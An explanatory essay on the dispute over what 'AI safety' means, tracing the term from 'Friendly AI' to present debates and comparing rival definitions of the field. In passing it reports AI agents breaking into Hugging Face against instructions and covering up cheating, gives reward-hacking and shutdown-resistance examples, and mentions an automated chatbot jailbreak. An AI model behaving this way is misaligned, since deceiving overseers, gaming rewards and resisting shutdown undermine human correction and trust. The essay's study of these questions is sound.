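# The dispute over what "AI safety" means: extinction risk, longtermism and present harms

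## What is the dispute over the words "AI safety" about?

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. People who work on AI disagree about which harms the field should cover. Many organisations that say they work on "AI safety" focus mainly on the risk that future systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Critics say that a general term has come to mean one agenda, promoted by a small philosophical movement and its funders, and that this draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. The dispute is several years old, but it intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, according to NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

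Two uses of the term from 2024 show how widely its meanings can differ. Late that year Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran an "AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge" with the auditing firm Humane Intelligence. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. More than 350 participants from nine countries tested four large language models for stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* states that the aim was to see how far cultural biases appear in the models' answers in everyday use, both in English and in regional languages.

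Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, wants another name for work like Singapore's. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes him as saying that keeping AIs from killing everyone and making banks' AIs lend fairly are different projects with different risks. They also need different people, because someone who can recognise an ethnic slur in Malay has no special advantage in judging whether a model could help a terrorist grow a pathogen.

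### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. The usual example is an AI system that kills everyone, but a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would also count, even if everyone survived. Critics focus on the word "prospects". In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) interprets "existential risk" as covering anything that prevents a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans, so that never building advanced AI would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who fears extinction can use the term without wanting such a utopia.

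A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity survives it. What counts as "very large" varies widely, even among events that humanity would survive. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a hostile opinion piece, describes a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which regulators would step in above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at $1 billion of damage. The essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, from autumn 2026, cites a 2019 warning about a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people.

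Present harms are harms that AI systems already cause. Crooked Timber (2023), an academic blog, mentions errors that denied people state benefits and mistranslated testimony that led to refugees losing their asylum claims. Sexual deepfakes of people who never consented are another example.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It first focused on global poverty, and many of its thinkers have since turned to AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the overriding one. Longtermists count the generations who would never be born among the losses of an extinction, as well as the people who would die. Effective altruism and longtermism are easy to confuse, and NPR comes close to confusing them when it describes effective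 altruists as generally believing in maximising humanity's long-term welfare. A donor who buys mosquito nets because they save the most lives per dollar is acting as an effective altruist but need not be a longtermist.

AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. Its members ask, for instance, whether facial recognition or software that screens job applications repeats old prejudices. Timnit Gebru, one of its best-known members, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models.

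Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in 2026, violating instructions and covering up cheating. The essay doubts that the agents acted of their own volition, but the episode is a failure of alignment either way. Some people treat "alignment" and "AI safety" as synonyms, and the connotations of both terms change over time. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* quotes a researcher who claims to do alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

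Almost every label in this debate implies criticism or praise, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary*. "Near-term" is a poor word for discrimination, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and it can make the people who study it sound short-sighted. "Long-term" flatters those who fear a loss of control over AI, and is probably inaccurate, since such a loss could do serious harm within a decade. "Ethics" is an odd name for one side because longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction excludes harms such as bias in police software, which is also a safety matter for the people it affects.

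### Four claims inside one criticism

Critics of "AI safety" often present a single complaint, but it contains four claims:

1. People have narrowed a general term until it means mainly the prevention of extinction and other catastrophes.
2. The institutions that use the term serve longtermist aims.
3. The risks these institutions stress are speculative, while the harms they neglect are documented.
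4. Attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources that present harms receive (the distraction claim).

Any one of these could be true while the other three were false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Each side accuses the other of changing what "AI safety" means. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that foundational work on AI safety always used a broad definition and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. According to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), the Blueprint, published in 2022, did treat discrimination and bias as matters of safety. Yudkowsky, by contrast, guessed that researchers on bias, having scorned the risk of extinction, were now broadening every word for anti-extinction work in order to kill that work. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* traces the term to practical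 problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

Old papers, mission statements and calls for grant applications can establish what people meant by "AI safety" in a given year, but not much else. For example, a health ministry with no interest in the distant future could restrict the term to tests of whether AI helps people make bioweapons, and do so on good evidence and with new money. The term's meaning would have narrowed, but the rest of the complaint would be false.

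Torres makes the strongest claim about the field's aims. In Torres's account, the field "as traditionally conceived" grew out of a wish to turn humanity into a new posthuman species, and an "aligned" superintelligence is one that delivers the resulting utopia. TPM's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* makes the looser observation that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere, both among the people who build AI and among those who warn about it.

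Ties like these are easy to document but hard to interpret. A shared funder could have influenced a research agenda. To show that the funder's philosophy did shape it, one would want grant and hiring records, the reasons staff give for their choices, and a comparison with people who reached the same priorities without that philosophy. Even that evidence would not settle whether the danger is real, because people with strange motives can be right. A longtermist foundation could also fund research on both bioweapons and biased lending, call all of it "AI safety", and use money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. In that case, only the claim about aims would be true.

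The contrast between speculative risks and documented harms partly reflects a real difference in evidence. Nobody can observe an extinction in advance, so the case for worrying about one has to rest on arguments, experiments and incidents involving weaker systems. Zeteo reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Crooked Timber complained that the conception of safety behind the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit looked to a future "hundreds of years from now". That criticism doesn't apply to people like Hubinger, who are worried about the next ten years, whether or not they are right.

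Bristow and colleagues treat the likelihood of uncontrollable AI agents as arguably one of the root disagreements, which leads to further disputes about urgency, money and even good faith. Evidence on that likelihood would include records of systems acting against instructions and the track record of earlier forecasts. Evidence on present harms would include audits, court cases and reports of injury. A speculative risk may still deserve work, and a well-documented harm may be small. The contrast between speculative risks and documented harms could be accurate even if everyone used "AI safety" in the broad sense, those who feared extinction feared it for their own children, and the two kinds of work had separate budgets.

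The distraction claim is the hardest to test because it is about cause and effect. Bristow and colleagues report the charge that talk of existential risk "hijacks" the conversation and turns regulators, academics and funders away from current harms. They also report that some on the other side deny any imbalance of resources. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* compares two events of 2026. The hacks by AI agents that summer produced a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation, with its predictions of extinction, later drew orders of magnitude more attention.

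Extinction therefore gets more press coverage than a more concrete danger, but it may not have diverted attention or resources from that danger. The same essay points out that hacks are in the news every day and that this one did no known harm to ordinary people, which would explain the thin coverage even without Coxon. A proper test would track press coverage, grants, staff and legislation on present harms before and after a surge of interest in extinction, and estimate what would have happened without the surge. Diversion can also happen without bad motives or bad evidence. A regulator with a fixed staff might move its auditors from hiring software to tests for loss of control because solid results had persuaded it that people now alive were in danger. The auditing of hiring software would still suffer, even if the regulator called both jobs "AI safety".

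### Who is arguing

AI ethics researchers and civil-society groups make most of the criticism, but not all of them dismiss distant risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to the extreme positions around superintelligence. Researchers such as Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, worry about extinction. Another group accepts some very large risks but is sceptical about extinction. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* takes this position. It holds that governments badly underinvest against pandemics and cyberattacks, which AI can make worse, and rejects both longtermism and the case for existential risk from AI. AI companies disagree among themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for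 a slowdown, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued against one. Governments take part by setting up institutes and choosing what to call them.

These groups overlap and misread one another. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* jokes that historians will have to explain why the ethicists mistook the safety researchers for accelerationists (people who want AI to advance as fast as possible) while the accelerationists mistook them for ethicists. Bristow and colleagues find a good deal of common ground between the ethics and alignment camps. Both want regulation and think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously.

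### Why the label matters

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains most clearly why the definition matters. A field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and which lines of research they take seriously. They also affect whom politicians and journalists consult as experts. The paper favours a definition that includes all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, but there are several rival definitions. The choice of definition can also affect funding. If a foundation invites proposals on "AI safety", the eligibility of a study of biased lending depends on what the foundation thinks the phrase means, and the applicant may never learn that the definition decided the outcome. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* extends the point to companies, which can shape regulation by influencing which risks get attention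 and whose expertise counts, even if they write none of it.

The label also affects what a public institute tests. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, which Albergotti thought was too much for any one body. He asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also taking on discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. The analogy is fair up to a point, but the United States has a separate agency for discrimination at work. If a safety institute is the only public body with the staff and access to test AI models, harms outside its definition of safety may go untested.

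A broad label also has political drawbacks, and people with opposite priorities complain about them. One attendee at a 2024 meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti of a worry that conservatives would come to equate "AI safety" with "woke AI", and that work against bioweapons would suffer by association with content moderation. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) responds to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Many allies of Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, applauded. But Chen warned that campaigners who accept the term may end up with audits and reporting requirements, and with less room to challenge the surveillance and the decline in workers' power that, in Chen's view, make AI profitable.

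Singapore has kept "AI safety" in the name of its red teaming challenge but changed what participants test. In the later edition, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested applications for data leaks instead of models for stereotypes.

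## How did "AI safety" come to be associated with human extinction?

Fear of artificial beings is much older than the phrase "AI safety", but histories of that fear often apply the phrase to all of it. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, opens with a golem legend from around 1630 and lists *Frankenstein* (1818) soon after. Finding out who narrowed the term and who widened it requires looking at the words people used at the time.

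### From "Friendly AI" to "safety engineering"

In the early 2000s the people most worried about superhuman machines called their goal "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in July 2000, and he published "Creating Friendly AI" in June 2001. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes a Friendly AI as one that is generally benevolent and whose actions benefit humanity on the whole. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that could improve itself to gain nearly absolute physical power, so he thought its character mattered a great deal. The institute was still hopeful. Its stated mission until 2006 was to create such a system, and it concentrated on the dangers only later.

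Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky still treated safety as one part of ethics in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), a draft handbook chapter. One section covered issues that might arise in the near future, and another covered keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted to separate safety from ethics. His *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) attacked "machine ethics", the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions, which is a different project from AI ethics. He told MIRI in an interview that he was particularly concerned about an artificial ethicist making life-or-death decisions. He proposed a new science of safety engineering instead, and challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove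 themselves safe even while repeatedly improving their own intelligence. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which he wrote with Joshua Fox, made a similar proposal and asked for systems with "human-friendly values". Fox worked with the Singularity Institute, so the phrase "safety engineering" had a direct link to the people who had been saying "Friendly AI".

Yampolskiy also wrote that he was naming a new field, though he acknowledged concrete work in it from 1998 onwards. He described a common theme of "AI safety research" as whether people could keep a superintelligent agent in sealed hardware so that it couldn't harm humankind.

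In *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI considered replacing the organization's term "Friendly AI", which he acknowledged might suggest an attempt to build C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*. He thought "AGI safety" would be easier to understand (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-like abilities). It also had political appeal, because people like being safe and governments like to say they fund public safety. A friend worried that other AI researchers would take the term as an accusation that their own work was unsafe, but Muehlhauser had never heard anyone react that way. In 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested "the alignment problem", and he and MIRI both began to use it in public.

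Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year and brought the worry to a much larger audience. His best-known example is a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could turn the Earth into a paperclip factory, and it would have a reason to stop anyone who tried to interfere. Limiting the target might not help, because a system told to make one million paperclips and then shut down could never be certain of its total, so it might keep counting forever and use more and more of the planet to do it. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book. Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

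### The 2015 letter and *Concrete Problems*

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter on 12 January 2015 after circulating it at a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 150 people signed at first, including Stephen Hawking and Musk, and the total later passed 8,000. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, wanted common ground between those who considered superintelligence an existential risk and those, like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided media coverage was damaging the field's reputation.

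The letter was short and pointed to a longer list of research topics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided that list into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term ones included unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability for self-driving cars. They also included the chance that automation would widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender. Beside these stood four engineering problems:

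- Verification: proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't behave badly anyway. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible may dump its dirt on the floor and clean it up again.
- Security: preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: letting people correct a system after it has started to operate.

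The long-term priorities were the same four problems, applied to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. For instance, such a system might resist being switched off because it couldn't finish its task once it was off. Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible probability of such systems was enough to justify a modest investment in research, as with home insurance. They did not claim that the systems were coming soon.

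The letter therefore covered jobs and privacy alongside superintelligence. But it described its goal as "robust and beneficial" AI, and "safety" was not yet the name for all these concerns. Journalists were quicker to use the word. The day after publication, Canada's public broadcaster ran a headline describing the letter as a call for AI to turn its focus to safety.

The best-known technical statement of "AI safety" appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, five years before Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Their subject was accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that a badly designed AI system causes. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

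1. **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
2. **Avoiding reward hacking.** The robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
3. **Scalable oversight.** People have no time to check every item the robot throws away, so it must learn from occasional feedback to bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones.
4. **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
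5. **Robustness to distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

In the first two cases, the designer has given the robot the wrong objective. In the third, the objective is sound, but it is impractical to check often whether the robot is meeting it. The last two concern mistakes a robot can make while learning, or because of what it has learned, even if its objective is correct.

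A designer can deduct points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might break. A more general remedy is to penalise the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the world, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. However, the robot would then resist every other change, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance when the robot is halfway across a room carrying a heavy box.

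None of this requires a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that focusing on extreme scenarios could make discussions needlessly speculative and imprecise. But they took up some questions that MIRI had studied more philosophically, such as "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own reward. They expected their approach to help against both short-term and long-term risks. In both the vase and paperclip factory examples, the basic fault is that a machine pursues the goal it was given and ignores everything the goal leaves out.

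The paper is less clear about whether fairness counts as AI safety. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy and fairness but said they would discuss a different class of problem. They also noted that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents, which suggests that the phrase did not usually cover fairness. Near the end, however, they listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", so both sides of the present dispute can quote the paper in their favour.

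A founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute later gave a more political explanation for the term. The director said that people concerned about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their cause more respectable by including ordinary problems, such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing, and cited *Concrete Problems* as the example. This is one insider's interpretation, and Amodei and colleagues said they set superintelligence aside for the sake of precision. But Muehlhauser's remark about what governments like to fund shows that at least some people in the community thought about how the word would sound.

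### Near-term and long-term safety

People in these years often divided the subject into "near-term" (or "short-term") and "long-term" safety. Near-term safety covered crashes of self-driving cars, and many people also included fairness, accountability and transparency, although the researchers who worked on cars had little to do with those who worked on fairness. Long-term safety meant keeping control of systems much more capable than people.

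Some researchers who feared extinction disliked the division because it assumed that extinction was far off. The term "long-term" also gives politicians an excuse to put off the problem. The 2015 priorities did not really assume that extinction was far off, since Russell and colleagues wrote of a non-negligible chance of success "in the foreseeable future", but that passage still appeared under a "long-term" heading.

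By 2021 some writers had included long-term risks in the definition of AI safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) states that AI safety focuses on long-term risks from the creation of AGI. In the next sentence it calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark paper, although that paper had deliberately avoided superintelligence five years earlier, and it goes on to discuss the robot and the vase. The future research director at the UK institute wrote in a doctoral thesis the same year that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on reducing existential risk, but that "alignment", a more specific term, had since become more popular.

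Some members of the community understood the term more broadly. In one online discussion, a participant preferred "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to mean ethical and security concerns in general. In another, somebody wanted "AI safety" to cover both AGI and narrower systems. Another participant worried that university departments would relabel their existing research as AI safety if there was money in it, as chemists had once relabeled theirs as nanotechnology.

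Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, dealt with the ambiguity by adding an adjective. They wrote about "existential safety", which they kept apart from the safety of present-day systems, and they described how the two were related:

- The AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk, because their abilities and uses were too limited.
- They did pose ordinary safety problems. A self-driving car can kill someone, and a solution that also works for more powerful systems would help with existential safety. A solution that fails for more powerful systems could create a false sense of security.
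- They also raised problems that people did not usually count as safety, such as fairness, accountability and transparency. These could become matters of existential safety if AI grew powerful enough, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public.

Critch and Krueger explained that people often left fairness out of AI safety because many fairness problems pose no immediate and direct risk to anyone's body or property. This sense of "safety" is older and more physical than the one either side now favours. It covers a car crash that kills one person but not a racist hiring tool.

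They also knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, even though they had reviewed MIRI's 2014 agenda on superintelligence. One possible reason they gave was that most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those. If so, the number of papers that mention extinction doesn't reliably show how many researchers were worried about it, and someone who read only the technical papers of the late 2010s could reasonably have thought that AI safety was about robots and cars.

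### The extinction statement and the wider label

Researchers Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. Late that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and public interest in AI rose sharply. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Two months later the Center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

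Hundreds of AI professors signed the one-sentence statement, as did leaders of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Critics could no longer say that only outsiders or philosophers worried about extinction. The statement left out everything the signatories might have disagreed on, including how likely extinction was, when it might happen and what to do about it.

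The statement does not contain the word "safety", but the organisation that published it has "AI Safety" in its name. That November, the British government held an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park. Many people outside the field probably first came across the phrase in 2023, in news stories about the risk of human extinction.

The Center's own work was broader than its statement on extinction. With researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, it found an automated way to get past the safeguards of chatbots that people were already using. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and his co-authors gave "safety" a wider scope than Amodei and colleagues had in 2016. The survey, which came a year before the extinction statement, added both the monitoring of AI systems and the effects of AI on the systems around it, such as cybersecurity threats that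 AI makes worse.

Officials and companies used the term much more broadly. In July 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former White House official, argued in *Science* that making advanced AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. Technology companies also had "trust and safety" teams, which deal with abuse and harmful content on their platforms, so the word "safety" had a separate history in the industry. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its trust and safety team. By March 2024 he found people using "AI safety" for nearly every possible drawback of automation, including which ethnicities an image generator should depict.

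Google's Gemini model had by then produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and some advocates feared that such incidents were hurting the whole AI safety movement. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Albergotti that the confusion of terms was deliberate and helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to be precise, so that someone worried about deepfakes would say "deepfakes". He guessed that "safety" already covered almost as much as it could and that people would soon start using other adjectives.

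### Taken over or widened?

Nelson says that other people tried to narrow a broad term, while Yudkowsky suspects that researchers on bias broadened a narrow one.

Nelson is right that people were concerned with making machines safe before the community around MIRI existed. Russell and colleagues quote a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. Amodei and colleagues mention engineers who formally verified the whole US federal system for preventing aircraft collisions, which did not require a belief in superintelligence. Nelson told Albergotti that academic researchers, and then trust and safety teams, were the first to work out what safe algorithmic systems would involve.

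But these examples do not amount to an established field called "AI safety" that included discrimination. The closest thing to one is the 2016 list of related problems, which comes from a paper mainly about accidents. Four years later, Critch and Krueger reported that people often did not count fairness as a safety problem. Albergotti writes that for most of the decade before 2024, a small group worried about catastrophe used the phrase colloquially, while people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields. The name was probably not taken from these researchers, since they weren't using it.

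Yudkowsky's version fits the dates better. Yampolskiy was using "AI safety engineering" for work on superintelligence by 2013, and MIRI was considering "AGI safety" as a replacement for "Friendly AI". This does not prove that the community coined "AI safety". Yampolskiy acknowledged predecessors, and someone could easily have combined two such ordinary words earlier.

The larger problem with Yudkowsky's version is that the widening began with researchers who had ties to the community, not with outsiders. These researchers did much of it in 2015 and 2016, and it helped them win over colleagues who would not have joined an effort to prevent human extinction. Many people inside the community kept using the term mainly for extinction. By 2023 it had a respectable public meaning, which covered accidents of every size, and a narrower one among people who knew one another. An official who read *Concrete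 Problems* and concluded that "AI safety" included harm from ordinary systems had read it correctly, although fraud and biased lending fell well outside its definition of an accident.

Critics are right that the term narrowed, and the clearest evidence is from 2016 to 2021. But the broad meaning was only a few years old by then, and discrimination had never been firmly established as part of it. Yudkowsky also guessed that bias researchers broadened the term to stop work on preventing extinction, but the only evidence he offered Albergotti was their scorn for the extinction risk. Nelson's 2023 article suggests a simpler motive, that she thought threats to people's rights made AI unsafe.

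## Which definitions of AI safety compete, and what does each leave out?

Old usage can show who changed the meaning of "AI safety", but it can't show which meaning people ought to adopt. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take up that question. They compare three conceptions of the field, which differ over what makes a research project count as AI safety:

- The Safety Conception: a project counts if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.
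- The Catastrophic Conception: AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future AI systems.
- The Engineering Conception: AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the risk. A project counts to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of that discipline to AI.

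The word "development" in the Safety Conception means that it covers harm a company does while building a system, for example to the people who label its training data. The word "aims" means that a project's purpose determines whether it counts, so research done purely for profit is excluded, even if it happens to prevent some harm.

### What researchers profess and what they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many AI safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but complain that these researchers often behave as though it were false. They draw on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's *manifest* concept, which its members think they are applying, and its *operative* concept, which determines how they classify cases. Suppose a foundation's website defines AI safety as reducing harm from AI, but its staff reject every proposal on privacy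 as off topic. The foundation's manifest concept is then broader than its operative one.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini support their claim that people profess something like the Safety Conception by quoting *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the US AI Safety Institute, Wikipedia and a research centre at Georgetown University. The match is loose, because *Concrete Problems* and the Georgetown definition both concern unintended behaviour and so leave out fraud in which a chatbot does exactly what the fraudster wants.

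Their evidence for the Catastrophic Conception is more direct. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the AI safety community in 2024, wrote that its members generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. That year, Dalrymple and colleagues described "the AI safety problem" as a threat to human survival or control. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Even the Wikipedia article, which defines the field broadly, says it is particularly concerned with existential risk.

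These quotations show that many people openly define the field by catastrophe. They are weaker evidence of a gap between the definition people profess and the one they apply, because a mission statement is also something people profess. Some are also ambiguous. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote in 2021 of an "emphasis" on long-term and rare but severe risks, and a field can emphasise one kind of harm without excluding others. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote about "AGI safety", which Harding and Kirk-Giannini interpret as his name for the whole field, but he may have been writing about only part of it. Records of the papers that conferences rejected and the proposals that funders turned down would be better evidence of such a gap.

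There is even less evidence that anyone holds the Engineering Conception. The main example is Weidinger and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed an approach "inspired by" system safety, but people can take inspiration from engineers without thinking that only engineering counts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some writers just want to borrow lessons, and they direct their argument at the stronger claim.

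### The argument for the Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a concept of AI safety should both explain what makes the field's standard research programmes parts of one field and help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause. They take the method of judging a concept partly by its practical effects from feminist philosophy, whose writers have asked what concept of gender it would be best to have. In their view, a definition of AI safety affects harm indirectly, through decisions about which projects to prioritise and which experts to consult.

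One argument for defining AI safety as preventing harm from AI starts from the field's variety. Some AI safety researchers write philosophical papers on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. Others work on anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs outside the range a system's designers intended. The two groups have little in common except the aim of preventing harm from AI.

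The Catastrophic Conception would divide the field oddly, because most technical work experiments on present models and applies to small harms as readily as to large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what its training data contained. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms, as when AI damages democratic processes so badly that people permanently lose political power. The Engineering Conception excludes the field's philosophers. A definition broader than the Safety Conception would admit projects unrelated to preventing harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't see what would then unite the field.

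A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could reply that people who fear extinction study present models because they hope the lessons will carry over to future ones, and that this hope unites their work too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this makes membership in the field depend on an extra premise, which they call gatekeeping. Two papers might report similar experiments, but only a researcher who already believed in the future danger would present the results in terms of it, so only that researcher's paper would count as AI safety.

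However, the Safety Conception also classifies projects by their aims. If one researcher runs an experiment to prevent harm and another runs the same experiment out of curiosity, only the first is doing AI safety. This excludes far fewer researchers than a definition limited to preventing catastrophe, because nearly anyone who studies how models fail can honestly claim to be reducing some harm.

To compare how well different definitions reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the "Safe Scenario", people rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing harm. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", they do the same but consider only catastrophic harms from future systems. In the "Engineering Scenario", they consider all harms but accept only projects and experts that use engineering methods. The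 restrictions in the last two scenarios automatically lower the ranking of some useful projects and exclude some useful experts, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that those communities would probably prevent less harm. They add that a narrow definition helps companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

This comparison proves less than it seems to. The community in the Safe Scenario does well because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that its members rank projects solely by how much harm they prevent. A definition determines only which projects are candidates, so a community could adopt the Safety Conception and still choose badly among them, by following fashion or pleasing funders.

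The comparison also looks at one community in isolation. If AI ethics researchers deal with bias while AI safety researchers deal with catastrophe, the two fields together may leave nothing out, just as a cardiology ward can turn away patients with broken legs if the hospital also has an orthopaedic ward. The division becomes a problem if one field presents itself as covering all of AI's harms and the government gives it all the funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about this because the boundary affects whom politicians treat as experts. Their worry is a good reason to be careful with the name "AI safety", but a weaker reason to merge the fields.

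### How wide can "harm" be?

The Safety Conception defines what belongs to the field but leaves the ranking of problems to other arguments. It includes both a biased advertisement and a pandemic, so it may seem too wide to be useful. Albergotti quotes the investor Mike Solana, who sees an obvious difference between the survival of civilisation and whether an image generator, asked for a car mechanic, draws enough women in headscarves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could agree with him that one matters more than the other without changing the definition.

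People who fear extinction might still worry that their work would lose its priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its *automatic* priority. Work on catastrophes will still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect that it doesn't.

The value of a project to prevent extinction depends heavily on the estimated reduction in risk. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, more than most audits of hiring software could save. Lowering it by one in a billion would save eight. The Safety Conception doesn't help researchers choose between these estimates, just as the definition of medicine doesn't help a doctor decide whom to treat first. Adopting this broader definition may therefore not change the field's priorities, since researchers who believe the larger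 estimate could accept the definition and continue the same work.

Specialised fields sometimes take a general name. Food safety officers look for salmonella and undeclared nuts but leave obesity and farm workers' wages to other people, and hardly anyone objects to the name. By that standard, people who work mainly on catastrophic risk could reasonably call their field "AI safety".

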